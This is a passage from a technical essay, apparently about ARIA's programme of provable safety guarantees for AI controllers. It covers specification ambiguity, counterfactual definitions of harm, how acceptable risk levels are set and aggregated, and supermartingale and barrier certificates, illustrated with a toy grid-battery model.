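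Some of the reference answers may also be wrong. Another aerospace requirement was to average the readings of two navigation modules "unless" the system switched to one module or GPS returned. GPT-4o wrote that the average applied whenever neither exception held, and Ma and colleagues marked this wrong. Their formula uses "until", which in its usual meaning requires one of the exceptions to happen eventually. A flight on which GPS never came back could then violate the requirement, which the engineers surely did not intend.

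Some apparent errors are ambiguities in the English. "First go to A, then proceed to B" may or may not forbid an earlier visit to B. When Saha and colleagues removed sentences with such ambiguities from one benchmark, their system's accuracy rose from 76% to 100%. Better models alone won't solve this, because an ambiguous sentence has no single correct translation.

Real rules are also much longer than benchmark sentences. Saha and colleagues had four generators, made from two language models at two settings each, translate sections of Virginia's driving law, averaging 273 words, into formulas. All four formulas had the same meaning for only 25% of the sections, compared with 87% of the sentences in a benchmark averaging nine words. Their system, NeuroSTAR, finds short runs that some candidate formulas allow and others forbid, asks a language model which runs the text allows, and uses the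 answers to revise the formulas. People then checked one run that violated each final formula, and in 89 of 106 cases they agreed that it broke the law. This is encouraging, but a formula could pass that test and still permit many other violations of the law.

Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, argues that checking specifications is the main bottleneck because only the user knows what the user meant. Examples can supply some of that knowledge. A good specification should accept results known to be correct and reject versions of them with deliberate mistakes. Using this method, Lahiri found a fault in a specification that expert reviewers had labelled "strong". The specification was for a program that lists the elements two lists share, but a program that always returned an empty list would have satisfied it.

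Lahiri also describes TiCoder, a tool that finds inputs on which several candidate programs give different results and has the user pick the right result. In a small study, it raised the share of AI-written code that 15 professional developers judged correctly from 40% to 84%. The study did not involve physical systems, but the method would suit the battery well. An engineer could look at a run in which the deviation reaches 0.21 Hz for one second and say whether it is acceptable. The answer would decide between two rows of the earlier table without the engineer having to read a formula. But the questions can only cover differences between the candidates, so if every candidate leaves out the battery's temperature, the engineer will not be asked about fire.

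## Deciding what counts as harm and how much risk is acceptable

Temporal logic can state a frequency limit exactly, but people care about the frequency only because hospital equipment may stop, traffic lights may fail and someone may get hurt if it goes wrong. A specification that mentions people directly has to define when a controller has harmed someone and how often it may do so, and better notation doesn't help much with either.

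### Harm compared with doing nothing

Suppose a power station fails, the lights go out and someone falls down the stairs in the dark. It would be unfair to count the fall against a battery that had done everything it could. Dalrymple therefore suggested comparing two versions of the same events, one with the AI controller and one in which the AI does nothing. In slightly simplified notation, the requirement is

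P(∃v: H(v, AI, ω) ∧ ¬H(v, nothing, ω)) < 1/10,000

where v is a person, H means "comes to harm", and ω stands for everything in the world model that chance decides. The symbols ∃, ∧ and ¬ mean "there is at least one", "and" and "not". To estimate the probability, a computer could draw one ω, such as a particular series of disturbances and equipment failures, and run the model twice with it. The draw counts against the controller if at least one person comes to harm in the first run but not in the second. Fewer than one draw in 10,000 may count.

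The formula counts accidents rather than victims, so an accident that injures a thousand people counts the same as one that injures one. A more serious flaw is that a controller that does nothing always passes, because its two runs are identical. In the toy model, an idle battery lets the frequency leave the ±0.2 Hz band in about a third of minutes, whereas the working controller lets this happen in one minute in ten million. The requirement is therefore useful only alongside another that makes the controller do its job.

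Dalrymple's revised thesis refers readers to work on harm by the computer scientist Joseph Halpern and others. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), Beckers, Chockler and Halpern say that an action harms someone if two conditions hold. The outcome must be worse for that person than a "default", roughly what they could reasonably expect, and taking that action rather than some alternative must have caused this outcome instead of a better one.

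Beckers and colleagues' test for causation can hold some facts fixed while changing the action. In one example, a military drone bombs a refugee camp by mistake just before rebels would have killed everyone in it. The refugees die in both of Dalrymple's runs, with and without the bombing, so his formula doesn't count their deaths. Beckers and colleagues hold fixed the fact that the rebels killed nobody. The refugees would then have lived if the drone hadn't bombed the camp, so by this test the drone harmed them.

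The default separates harming people from failing to help them. A diner who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters rely on tips, but not in a country where nobody expects one. For a grid, the default could be an uninterrupted supply or the supply customers had before the battery was installed. Beckers and colleagues give no general rule for choosing the default and accept that reasonable people will disagree.

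The list of alternatives can matter just as much. In another example from Beckers and colleagues, a self-driving car will hit a stationary car in 8 seconds, but its driver, Bob, needs 10 seconds to take over. The car steers into a safety fence and injures him. If the only alternative was to do nothing, the car harmed Bob but prevented something worse, which they don't count as "strict" harm. Bob replies that the car should have alerted him, because he could have swerved around the obstacle. If the model includes alerting him as an option and Bob is right about his driving, the car did strictly harm him. The manufacturer decides what the car can do, and has an obvious interest in leaving that option out of the model.

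### How much harm?

How harm is defined can greatly change the numbers. *Quantifying Harm* (2022), also by Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, compares two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients.

| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cures the patient | 60% | 80% |
| Kills the patient | 0% | 20% |
| Has no effect, so half of these patients die | 40% | 0% |
| Total deaths | 20% | 20% |
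| Harmed, compared with no treatment | 0% | 10% |
| Harmed, according to Beckers and colleagues | 16% | 20% |

Doctors prefer the first treatment although the death rates are equal. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, explain this by comparing each treatment with a default action, here no treatment, much as ARIA's formula does. By this measure, the second treatment harms 10% of patients, because half of the 20% it kills would have recovered without it. Beckers and colleagues count all 20% as harmed, because the treatment killed them. They also say the first treatment harms 16% of patients, because four-fifths of the 20% who die after it would have survived with the second.

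Beckers and colleagues object that if no treatment is the default, a hospital that treats nobody harms nobody. Richens and colleagues reply that their rivals' definition is too permissive and counts harmless actions as harmful. Both objections seem right. Under either definition, the first treatment would have harmed nobody before the second was invented, but under Beckers and colleagues' definition, the invention raises the first treatment's harm to 16%. A certificate based on that definition could become invalid whenever someone designed a better controller. A more practical baseline for a grid would be the control method already in use, because it actively manages the grid and is unlikely to change every month.

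### Why trials can't settle it

Suppose engineers test an emergency-braking controller in a very large number of near-collisions. Someone suffers an injury in 2% of cases with the controller and in 5% without it. The specification allows the controller to cause an injury in at most 1% of cases. The results are compatible with both of these situations:

| | The controller causes no injuries | The controller causes all the remaining injuries |
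|---|---|---|
| Injury with or without the controller | 2% | 0% |
| Injury only with the controller | 0% | 2% |
| Injury only without the controller | 3% | 5% |
| No injury either way | 95% | 93% |

In both columns, injuries occur in 2% of cases with the controller and in 5% without it. The controller meets the 1% limit in one and breaks it in the other. More trials won't help, because each near-collision happens only once, either with the controller or without it. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, proves that this problem remains even with unlimited data, except in special cases. If a is the injury rate with the controller and b the rate without it, the share of cases in which the controller causes an injury can be anything from

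max(0, a − b) to min(a, 1 − b)

which here is 0 to 2%.

More detailed data can narrow the range. Suppose half the near-collisions happen in tunnels, where the injury rate is 4% with the controller and zero without it. In the other half, the rate is zero with the controller and 10% without it. The overall rates are still 2% and 5%, but the controller must have caused every injury that still occurs, so it breaks the limit. Often, though, the available data still leave a wide range.

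A world model gives a single answer because it runs both versions with the same ω. In the toy battery model, the same disturbances hit the grid whether or not the battery acts. This causal assumption would be false if electricity traders responded to the battery. For the braking controller, the remaining injuries might happen in one model because the car is too close to stop, and in another because it brakes sharply and the vehicle behind hits it. Both models could reproduce the trial results perfectly. Crash investigators might be able to tell which is right, but a statistician with only the injury rates could not.

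The answer can matter even to someone who cares mainly about the overall result. Beckers and colleagues describe a medical debate in which one side would use any treatment that improves the average outcome, while the other gives extra weight to patients the treatment harms. In the second column of the table, the controller prevents five injuries for every two it causes. Anyone who thinks causing an injury is more than 2.5 times as bad as failing to prevent one should reject the controller in the second column but accept it in the first.

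A stricter requirement, that the total injury rate stay below 1%, avoids the problem. The controller can't cause more injuries than occur while it is running, so a proof that the requirement is met also shows that the rate of injuries it causes is below 1%. The proof needs no comparison with events that never happened, and trials can check its conclusion. However, the controller must also make up for accidents it didn't cause. In this example, it would have to halve an injury rate that is already well below what it would be without the controller.

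### Concepts without a formula

Some concepts in a safety rule have no obvious physical definition. A rule might require a car to slow down for pedestrians, or a care robot to stop when a patient is in distress. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, propose letting a second neural network, the "specification network", recognise such concepts. If f is the network that drives the car, g is a network trained only to recognise stop signs and x is a camera image, the rule becomes

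if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate".

A verifier can translate both networks into equations and search for an image that breaks the rule. If no such image exists, the verifier has proved that the rule holds for every possible image.

Xie and colleagues tried this on very small networks, with at most 105 neurons between input and output, that recognised handwritten digits or German traffic signs. One rule required the main network to name the right class whenever the specification network recognised it. The verifier proved that all the traffic-sign networks followed this rule. The digit networks all failed, except in one case where the verifier ran out of time. Xie and colleagues suspect that the traffic-sign networks passed because the images had been shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels.

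The proof does not show that the specification network is right. If g misses one stop sign in a thousand, the car may drive past that sign without breaking the rule. The two networks may also both miss the same signs, such as those partly covered by snow. Xie and colleagues therefore recommend training g on different data and preferably giving it a different design. They also suggest that regulators could supply specification networks. This would stop a manufacturer from choosing a lenient one, but a regulator's network could still be wrong.

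Engineers can measure some of this error. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) builds concepts from general-purpose vision networks, which turn images into lists of numbers so that similar scenes get similar numbers. An image can count as an example of a concept if its numbers are close enough to those of a reference image. A statistical method called conformal prediction uses known examples to set that threshold. With n known examples, the lowest useful limit it can put on the chance of missing a new one is about 1 in n + 1, provided the new example comes from the same source as the old ones. To get the chance below one in a million, engineers would need about a million examples. If they had only 999, the possible error would be one in a thousand, which is a thousand times larger than a proven failure rate of one in a million for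 the rest of the system.

For pedestrians, as described earlier, engineers can avoid the problem by specifying collisions instead of images. This doesn't work for distress, because a model of where people are and how they move doesn't represent how they feel. The specification would have to rely on outward signs such as crying or a raised heart rate. A robot trained to avoid those signs might learn to avoid patients who are likely to cry.

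### Harms nobody listed

A verifier can check only for harms that the specification includes. ARIA's formula appears to cover every person, but v stands only for people in the world model, and H covers only the injuries included in its definition. For example, a grid controller might turn down thousands of heat pumps to keep the frequency steady on a winter night. If the world model leaves out the temperature inside homes, a proof about the frequency can be correct while elderly people become dangerously cold.

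Delayed harm is easy to miss because a certificate covers a limited period. For example, a battery might be able to run at full power for only 30 minutes during a shortage that lasts an hour. A one-minute certificate could keep being renewed until the battery is almost empty, when it is too late for the backup controller to do anything. Engineers can prevent this by also requiring the battery to end each minute with enough energy for a safe handover. A controller that wears out the battery's cells and causes a fire five years later is harder to guard against, because the model would need to include the ageing of the cells, which engineers understand less well than the next minute of grid frequency.

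Effects also cross the boundary of the model. Dalrymple gives the example of a pandemic lockdown that changes the demand for electricity. He hoped that experts and AI systems would together describe "all the causal pathways by which task-specific AI deployments may cause harm". In his revised thesis, he sets the programme itself the more modest goal of proving guarantees over limited periods, focusing particularly on harm from within the system.

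No test can show that a list of harms is complete. Accident reports and independent critics can reveal some omissions. In her 2026 thesis, Ammann calls for software that shows people hidden assumptions and unusual cases. She writes that as AI does more of the proving, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions that people have to audit.

Limits on actions can prevent some harms that nobody thought of. If a battery can never exceed a certain power or change its output faster than a certain rate, it can't cause an accident that would require it to do either. These limits also make the battery less useful, and they don't prevent harm from ordinary actions, as with the heat pumps.

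### Choosing the number

ARIA wants AI to have quantitative safety guarantees like those people expect for nuclear power and passenger aviation. Both industries use numerical limits, but the limits apply to very different events.

| Field | Event | Usual limit | Approximate limit per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large civil aircraft | One type of system failure that would be catastrophic | 1 in a billion per flight hour | 1 in a billion |
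| Machinery, highest level (SIL 3) | Dangerous failure of a safety function, such as an emergency stop | 1 in 10 million per hour | 1 in 10 million |
| Existing nuclear reactors | Severe damage to the reactor core | 1 in 10,000 per year | 1 in 90 million |

The machinery limit is numerically a hundred times weaker than the aviation limit, but a failed emergency stop injures someone only if there is also an emergency. Similarly, damage to a reactor core may release little radiation if the containment building holds. The toy battery's limit of one in a million per minute is 60,000 times weaker than the aviation limit. That may be acceptable for leaving the ±0.2 Hz band, which is only a warning sign, but not for causing a national blackout.

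Regulators derived the aviation figure by dividing a total risk allowance among possible failures. Serious accidents had been happening about once in a million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to have no more than one such system-caused accident in 10 million hours. They assumed that an aircraft had about a hundred possible catastrophic failures, and gave each a hundredth of that allowance. A certified controller would likewise need a share of the risk allowed for the whole aircraft, grid or factory. Otherwise, ten controllers could each use the entire allowance and together create ten times the permitted risk.

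The failures allowed by an hourly limit also add up across a fleet. The expected number of failures is the number of devices multiplied by the hours each one runs and by its hourly failure rate. A million home batteries running all year would have about nine failures at the aviation limit and nearly 900 at the machinery limit. Even in nuclear power, the roughly 400 reactors operating worldwide could average one core-damage accident every 25 years without exceeding the limit.

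This average is the same whether or not the failures are related, but the consequences may differ. If a million batteries run the same software, one unusual event could make thousands fail together. Safety engineers distinguish a single large accident from many small ones using F–N curves, which show how often (F) accidents kill at least a given number of people (N). ARIA's formula can't make this distinction because it depends only on whether anyone came to harm.

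Countries disagree about where the curve should lie. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site as intolerable if it exceeds one in 5,000 per year. The traditional Dutch guideline for hazardous sites puts the threshold at one in 2.5 million for the same number of deaths. The Dutch figure is not a strict limit, but a 500-fold gap between two rich neighbouring countries suggests that engineers have no neutral number to look up.

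Meeting a risk limit isn't always enough, because British law generally requires companies to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable. A company with a certificate for a one-in-a-million risk may still have to reduce the risk if a cheap change would lower it to one in 10 million.

### Combining people's preferences

People's attitudes to small risks also depend on how the risks arise. Beckers and colleagues discuss a puzzle by the philosopher Alastair Norcross in which five million people each face a one in a million risk of death, so the expected number of deaths is five. Most people seem to find this acceptable when the risk comes from driving to buy headache pills, but they consider it worse than one certain death when it comes from poisonous gas. Beckers and colleagues think people treat the familiar risk of driving as zero and exaggerate the unfamiliar risk of gas. After the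 September 2001 terrorist attacks, many Americans drove instead of flying, and deaths rose as a result.

A survey that only asks people what probability of harm they would accept may measure how frightening the question sounds. A better survey would ask about several familiar and unfamiliar risks, give the expected number of victims for each, and let people revise answers that conflict.

People will give different answers even after careful thought. Suppose three people would accept yearly blackout risks of one in a million, one in 100,000 and one in 1,000. The average is about one in 3,000, which is determined almost entirely by the most tolerant person's answer. The median is one in 100,000, and nobody can move it closer to their own preference by exaggerating. But if the strictest person depends on a ventilator at home, the median may still be unfair. Beckers and colleagues suggest adding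 a penalty when the average harm to a group named in advance exceeds the average for everyone by more than a set amount. Someone still has to choose the groups, the amount and the penalty.

ARIA gave this work its own area, TA1.4, on "sociotechnical integration". In October 2024, Dalrymple offered £3.4m for projects of up to 18 months. He asked for ways to help people deliberate about acceptable risk, "bargaining solutions" for when their goals conflict, and methods of drawing F–N curves for high-stakes AI. He planned a further £1m to study how the resulting systems would affect society.

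ARIA funded six teams, two of which work most directly on these questions. Markus Brill at the University of Warwick leads a project on combining safety preferences using social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, and Aviv Ovadya of the AI & Democracy Foundation leads another on writing AI specifications through public deliberation. The other four projects cover AI that follows the law, formal models of society, the governance of AI research organisations, and ways to verify an AI system without revealing private information about it.

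Brill's project supported *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026), which applies social choice theory to collective consent. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) addresses the related problem of choosing one controller for people with different goals. It represents each controller by how often it takes each action in each situation, so that all possible controllers form a geometric shape. The volume of any part of this shape measures the share of possible controllers it contains. A voting rule could then let each person approve, for example, the best tenth of controllers by their own standards. This avoids having to compare one person's lost income with another's lost sleep, but people with little at stake may get as much influence as those with a great deal at stake.

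None of these projects appears to have produced an agreed risk limit for a real system. Ammann's goal is for specifications to be "defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection". Such methods would be easier to judge if a team used one to set a risk limit for one of ARIA's pilot systems, then repeated the exercise with a second group of affected people. If the two limits differed a thousandfold, the method would not be ready for use in a certificate.

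### Can anyone specify physical safety?

Sceptics can cite these difficulties as evidence that nobody can define physical safety mathematically, the objection TA1 was meant to refute. The philosopher Ben Bradley, whom Beckers and colleagues quote, calls harm "a Frankensteinian jumble" and thinks better-behaved concepts should replace it. Safety also depends on context, since a robot arm movement that is harmless in an empty room may be fatal when a child is standing nearby. Every exception added to a rule can need further exceptions, and a capable AI system may find cases that the rule's writers missed.

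The usual reply is that a narrow task needs only a narrow specification. A battery controller doesn't need a theory of human welfare, because it can only change how much power the battery supplies or absorbs. Engineers can list the main ways this might hurt someone, such as fire, unstable frequency, overloaded equipment and loss of supply. They can then replace "harm" with measurable limits on temperature, frequency and current, much as Bradley recommends. Aircraft and lifts already operate safely under incomplete specifications.

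This reply is convincing for a battery with fixed power limits, but it weakens as a system gains more ways to act. A controller that also sets electricity prices and switches off customers' heating can hurt people in many more ways. No short list could cover the possible effects of an AI agent with internet access and a budget. Aircraft are also safe in large part because decades of investigations into fatal accidents identified hazards that were then added to the specifications. A new kind of AI system would start without that experience.

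A partial specification can still be useful despite the sceptics' argument. A proof that a battery won't overheat is valuable even if the battery could do harm in some other way, as long as nobody presents it as proof that the battery is safe in general. The argument also doesn't show how many serious harms a careful team would miss. ARIA could test this by asking independent engineers to look for accidents that a pilot project's specification permits, as its cybersecurity Red Team does for software. The teams working on physical systems would first have to publish their specifications in full.

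## Bounding the probability of failure

A specification that limits the probability of failure requires a proof that the closed loop stays below that limit. The interval calculation described earlier is one way to prove this. The main alternative is a certificate function, which assigns a number to every state and bounds the risk by limiting how much that number can grow per step. Control engineers used such functions on systems without randomness long before anyone applied them to probabilities.

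### Systems without randomness

Suppose the toy battery faces no disturbances, so that x′ = 0.8x, and let V(x) = x². One second later V is (0.8x)² = 0.64x², so V falls by 36% every second, whatever the deviation. V is zero only at 50 Hz, so the frequency settles there.

Engineers call V a Lyapunov function. It behaves like the energy of a marble rolling in a bowl. Friction keeps reducing the energy, so we can tell that the marble must end up at the bottom without calculating its path. Abate (2025) notes in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* that engineers usually build these functions by hand, often from the physics of the system. Computer scientists use a similar method to prove that a program will finish, by finding a positive quantity that falls at every step.

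A safety proof needs less than this, because a system can be safe without ever settling down. A barrier function B has to meet three conditions:

- B is zero or negative at every permitted starting state.
- B is positive at every unsafe state.
- B never increases from one step to the next.

B starts at or below zero and can't increase, so the system can't reach an unsafe state. For the battery, B(x) = x² − 0.01 works. It is at most −0.0096 at the start and more than 0.03 outside the ±0.2 Hz band. The same function proves the safety of a controller that corrects 200% of the deviation each second. That controller turns a deviation of 0.02 Hz into −0.02 Hz and back forever, so the frequency never settles but stays within the band.

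Barrier certificates can be constructed without computing the set of states a system can reach, so the method can deal directly with nonlinear equations and uncertain quantities (Prajna, Jadbabaie and Pappas, 2007, *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates*).

Barrier functions can also handle disturbances of limited size. If w could never exceed 0.04 Hz in either direction, a deviation inside the band would be at most 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.04 = 0.2 Hz a second later, so the battery would be safe forever. But the toy model's disturbance is Gaussian and has no maximum, so no barrier function of this kind exists for it, and the proof has to use probabilities.

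### The bound and its proof

When disturbances are random, V can go up or down, so the proof follows its expected value. This is the average over all possible disturbances, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose that a function V and two numbers L and c meet these conditions:

- V is never negative.
- V is at least L at every unsafe state.
- From every safe state, the expected value of V one step later is at most c higher than V is now.

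Then the probability of reaching an unsafe state within N steps is at most

(V(start) + cN) / L.

To prove this, suppose the system runs for N steps but freezes as soon as it fails. Each step adds at most c to the expected value of V while the system is running, and nothing once it is frozen, so the expected value at the end is at most V(start) + cN. Let p be the probability that the run failed. At the end, V is at least L in the failed runs and at least zero in the others, so its expected value is at least pL. Hence pL ≤ V(start) + cN, and dividing by L gives the bound.

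The last step uses the same reasoning that limits how many millionaires a village can have. If nobody is in debt and the average wealth is £10,000, at most 1% of the villagers can have £1m or more.

If c is zero, V is a supermartingale, and the bound is V(start)/L however long the system runs. *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Giacobbe and Roy, 2025) credits the basic result to Harold Kushner in 1965. Prajna and colleagues turned it into a method for verifying safety. *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) credits later researchers with adding the allowance c. The same theory covers this case, because V plus c times the number of steps remaining is itself a supermartingale.

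The toy battery needs the allowance because it is certain to leave the band eventually, so no function with c = 0 can prove that its probability of ever leaving is below 1. *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems* (Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2023) makes the same point about additive Gaussian noise in general.

V must be at least L at all unsafe states, including those far outside the band, because one large disturbance could carry the system there. If engineers know only a range for the spread of the disturbances, c must cover the worst value in that range.

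### Two certificates for one battery

The simplest candidate is again V = x². The next deviation is 0.8x + w, and its square has an expected value of 0.64x² + 0.0004, where 0.0004 is the variance of the disturbance. The expected change in V is therefore 0.0004 − 0.36x². This is largest at x = 0, so c = 0.0004. At the edge of the band, L = 0.2² = 0.04, and at the worst permitted start, V = 0.02² = 0.0004. Over 60 seconds the bound is

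(0.0004 + 60 × 0.0004) / 0.04 = 0.61.

A guarantee that the battery fails in at most 61% of minutes is useless. The bound is this high because x² is only 100 times larger at the edge of the band than at the worst starting point, so even a small rise in its average allows many failures.

A steeper function does much better. Let V = exp(300x²), where exp(y) means e to the power y. For a Gaussian disturbance with standard deviation σ, a standard formula gives the expected value of exp(a(m + w)²) as

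exp(am² / (1 − 2aσ²)) / √(1 − 2aσ²)

as long as 2aσ² is below 1. With a = 300, σ = 0.02 and m = 0.8x, this is about 1.147 exp(252.6x²). The expected rise in V is again largest at x = 0, where it is 1.147 − 1, so c is about 0.147. L is e¹², or about 162,755, and V at the worst start is about 1.13. The bound becomes

(1.13 + 60 × 0.147) / 162,755 ≈ 0.00006

or 0.006%. This is about 10,000 times lower than the first bound, although the controller, the grid and the disturbances are exactly the same. An engineer who stopped after trying x² might have rejected a good controller because of a bad certificate.

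| Certificate function | Bound on failure within a minute |
|---|---|
| x² | 61% |
| exp(300x²) | 60 in a million |
| exp(395x²) | 4 in a million |
| The probability of failing within the next minute | 2 in 10 million |
| True value | 1 in 10 million |

Even 0.006% is several hundred times the true value. Replacing 300 with 395 gives roughly the best bound provable with a function of this shape, which is still above the target of one in a million. With a much larger number, c grows faster than L and the bound gets worse again.

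The fourth function in the table shows that a much better certificate exists. Let V(x) be the probability that the battery fails within the next 60 seconds, starting from x. V is 1 at every unsafe state and about one in ten million at the start. Its expected rise in one step is the probability that the first failure happens in the 61st second, which is about two in a billion from any safe state. Adding 60 of these rises to the starting value gives a bound of about two in ten million. This function has no neat formula, but a computer can approximate it closely on a grid.

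Part of the remaining error comes from using the same value of c for every deviation. With V = exp(300x²), the proof adds 0.147 to the bound on the expected value of V every second, but V rises by that much on average only when the deviation is zero. The expected value levels off at about 1.7, while the bound reaches almost 10 by the end of the minute.

A time-varying certificate avoids this by using a different function for each second. If each function gives the exact probability of failing in the time left, the expected value stays constant and the bound equals the true risk. But a computer has to find 61 functions instead of one.

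### From a minute to a year

Multiplying 0.006% by the 525,600 minutes in a year gives about 32. No probability can exceed 1, so the certificate proves nothing about the risk over a year, even though the true yearly risk is only about 6%. To prove a yearly risk below 1% this way, engineers would need a bound of about two in 100 million per minute. That is below the true risk per minute, so they would need a better controller as well as a better certificate.

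Multiplying also assumes that every minute begins within ±0.02 Hz, which more than half of them don't. The simplest solution is to use one certificate for a longer period. The proof never requires the system to return to its starting range, because the term cN already covers wherever it has drifted. For an hour, exp(300x²) gives

(1.13 + 3,600 × 0.147) / 162,755 ≈ 0.33%.

This is slightly lower than 60 times the one-minute bound, because the starting value counts only once. But the bound still grows steadily and reaches 100% after about 13 days.

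The other solution is to renew a one-minute certificate every minute, with a wider starting range. If the deviation may start anywhere within ±0.1 Hz, V(start) rises to about 20 and the one-minute bound to 0.018%. The deviation will be outside that range at the start of roughly 1,400 minutes a year. The certificate can't be renewed for those minutes, so something else, such as a backup controller, has to take over. A claim about the whole year would have to include the risk during those minutes.

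### Reaching a target safely

Systems often have to reach a goal as well as stay within limits. After a disturbance, for example, a battery should also return the grid's frequency to normal. A "reach-avoid" requirement covers both by setting a minimum probability that the system reaches a target without first entering an unsafe state.

The certificate for this is a reach-avoid supermartingale. V must again be non-negative and at least L at unsafe states. In every safe state outside the target, its expected value must fall by at least a fixed amount ε at each step. Because V can't go below zero, it can't keep falling for ever, so the system must eventually reach either the target or an unsafe state. The probability that it reaches an unsafe state first is at most V(start)/L. Cao and colleagues also describe a version in which V must fall by a fixed percentage instead.

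Suppose the battery starts 0.1 Hz off and must get back to within 0.06 Hz before leaving the ±0.2 Hz band. Both earlier functions fall on average everywhere outside this target. With x², the chance of success is at least 1 − 0.01/0.04 = 75%. With exp(300x²), it is at least 99.98%. Neither figure depends on a time limit, even though the battery is certain to leave the band if it runs for ever.

Small changes to the conditions can make such a result useless. Cao and colleagues analyse an older rule with two functions, one of which has to bound the probability of ever leaving the safe set, even after the system has reached its target. For Gaussian disturbances and a bounded safe set, that probability is 100%, so the rule proves nothing about the battery, even though the battery almost always recovers. The rule is better suited to cases where nothing that happens after reaching the target matters,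 such as a program that stops.

### Richer temporal requirements

Abate and colleagues extend this approach to all of linear temporal logic, in work that ARIA partly funded. Their proof has two parts. A supermartingale bounds the probability that the system ever leaves a chosen region, and other functions show that the system is certain to meet the requirement if it stays there. If the probability of leaving is at most 38%, the requirement holds with probability at least 62%.

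Those figures come from their example of a gambler who starts with £10 and, in each round, wins £1 with probability 0.51 or loses £1 with probability 0.49. The gambler has an advantage, but the chance of eventually losing everything is still about 67.03%. The proof of a lower limit on this chance considers the region where the gambler has less than £50 and uses two functions. The first gives an upper limit of 38% on the probability of ever reaching £50. The second is the amount the gambler still needs to reach £50. It falls by 2p per round on average and can't become negative, so the gambler can't stay between £0 and £50 for ever. The chance of ruin is therefore at least 62%. Extending the region to £200 raises this lower limit to 67.02%.

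A requirement in temporal logic may also depend on what has already happened, such as whether an alarm has sounded. Abate and colleagues therefore add a finite-state machine to the model to track progress through the formula. The requirement then becomes a set of rules of the form "if A happens infinitely often, B must too". For each rule, they look for a function whose expected value falls during A, may rise by a limited amount during B, and doesn't rise at other times.

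For example, an operator might require that the deviation always returns to within ±0.06 Hz, however often it strays. The function x² proves that this happens with probability 1, because its expected value falls by almost 0.0009 or more per second outside that range and rises by at most 0.0004 per second inside it. The same battery has zero probability of keeping the deviation within ±0.2 Hz for ever, so always returning to a range and always staying within one need very different certificates.

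Abate and colleagues also built a program that searches for certificates made of polynomials, which are expressions such as 3x² − 2x + 1. The degree of a polynomial is its highest power. Using polynomials of degree 2, the program proved in about 9 seconds that the gambler's chance of ruin is at least 38.0%. Degree 5 raised this limit to 62.1% but took 88 seconds. A separate search showed that the chance is at most 67.1%. Having both limits helps engineers find the cause when the upper limit on the probability of failure is too high. If the lower limit is also above what the specification allows, the controller itself doesn't meet the specification, but if the lower limit is close to zero, engineers should try a better certificate first.

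These are small problems with one main variable, and none involves a neural network or a power grid. *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) proposes another certificate, for showing that a system meets a temporal requirement with any chosen probability. The paper acknowledges that the method is incomplete, meaning that a system can meet its requirement without having a certificate of this type.

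### When a certificate must exist

In a sense every safe system has a certificate, because the function that gives the exact probability of failure in the time left always meets the conditions. But anyone who already knew that function wouldn't need a certificate, so in practice it matters whether the system also has one that a computer can search for. If every safe system did, a failed search would only mean that engineers should look harder.

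*Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (Lavaei, Soudjani and colleagues, 2021) describes theorems showing that, for certain broad classes of systems without randomness, every safe system has a barrier certificate.

Abate and colleagues consider requirements on random systems that don't depend on any finite opening period, such as returning to a target again and again. They show that there is always a region for which the first half of their proof gives a bound as close as desired to the true probability, or equal to it if the system has finitely many states. The result doesn't guarantee that the functions needed for the second half exist, or that any of the functions has a simple formula.

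Three papers from 2026 come closer to something computable. All three require the true probability to be better than the limit, not just equal to it.

*Converse Barrier Certificates for Set-Based Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification* (Xue and Ong, 2026) deals with a whole set of starting states. An earlier theorem guaranteed a reach-avoid certificate for any single starting state, using a function that gives slightly less weight to later arrivals at the target than to earlier ones. The size of this discount could depend on the starting state, and might shrink towards zero across a set of them. Xue and Ong prove that one discount works for the whole set if it is closed and bounded and the system's equations are continuous.

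Their function may still contain jumps, which are hard for a computer to approximate. *Sufficient and Necessary Continuous Barrier-like Conditions for Discrete-Time Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification* (Xue, 2026) proves that a polynomial certificate exists under stronger assumptions, including that the system can move only a limited distance in a single step. That limit rules out Gaussian disturbances and therefore the toy battery.

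*Sufficient and Necessary Smooth Barrier-Like Conditions for Continuous-Time Finite-Horizon Safety Verification* (Xue, 2026) gives the third result, which concerns whether a system that changes continuously under random noise stays safe for a fixed period. The safe set must be bounded with a smooth edge, and the noise must act in every direction. A version of the toy battery whose deviation followed a continuous equation with steady Gaussian noise would meet these conditions, so a time-varying polynomial certificate would exist for any risk limit above the true risk.

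When a system's equations are also polynomials, the results in both of Xue's papers guarantee that a computer can eventually find the certificate with sum-of-squares programming. This method uses the fact that a sum of squares can't be negative. For V = x², for example, the condition on c requires that 0.0004 − (0.0004 − 0.36x²) never be negative. The expression equals (0.6x)², so the condition holds. Solvers can search efficiently for such expressions among polynomials of a given degree, and if they fail, engineers can raise the degree and try again.

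The search may take a long time to succeed, because the theorems put no practical limit on the degree of polynomial needed. *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2026) tested an aircraft model with three variables that reached its target safely in about 99% of simulations. Single polynomials of degree 10 and 20 proved only that the probability was at least zero, while one of degree 24 proved it was at least 90%. Functions of degree 6 that changed over the first ten steps proved at least 98%, in about 70 seconds instead of seven minutes. Engineers whose search failed at degree 20 would therefore have learned almost nothing about the aircraft.

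### Certificates or finite abstraction

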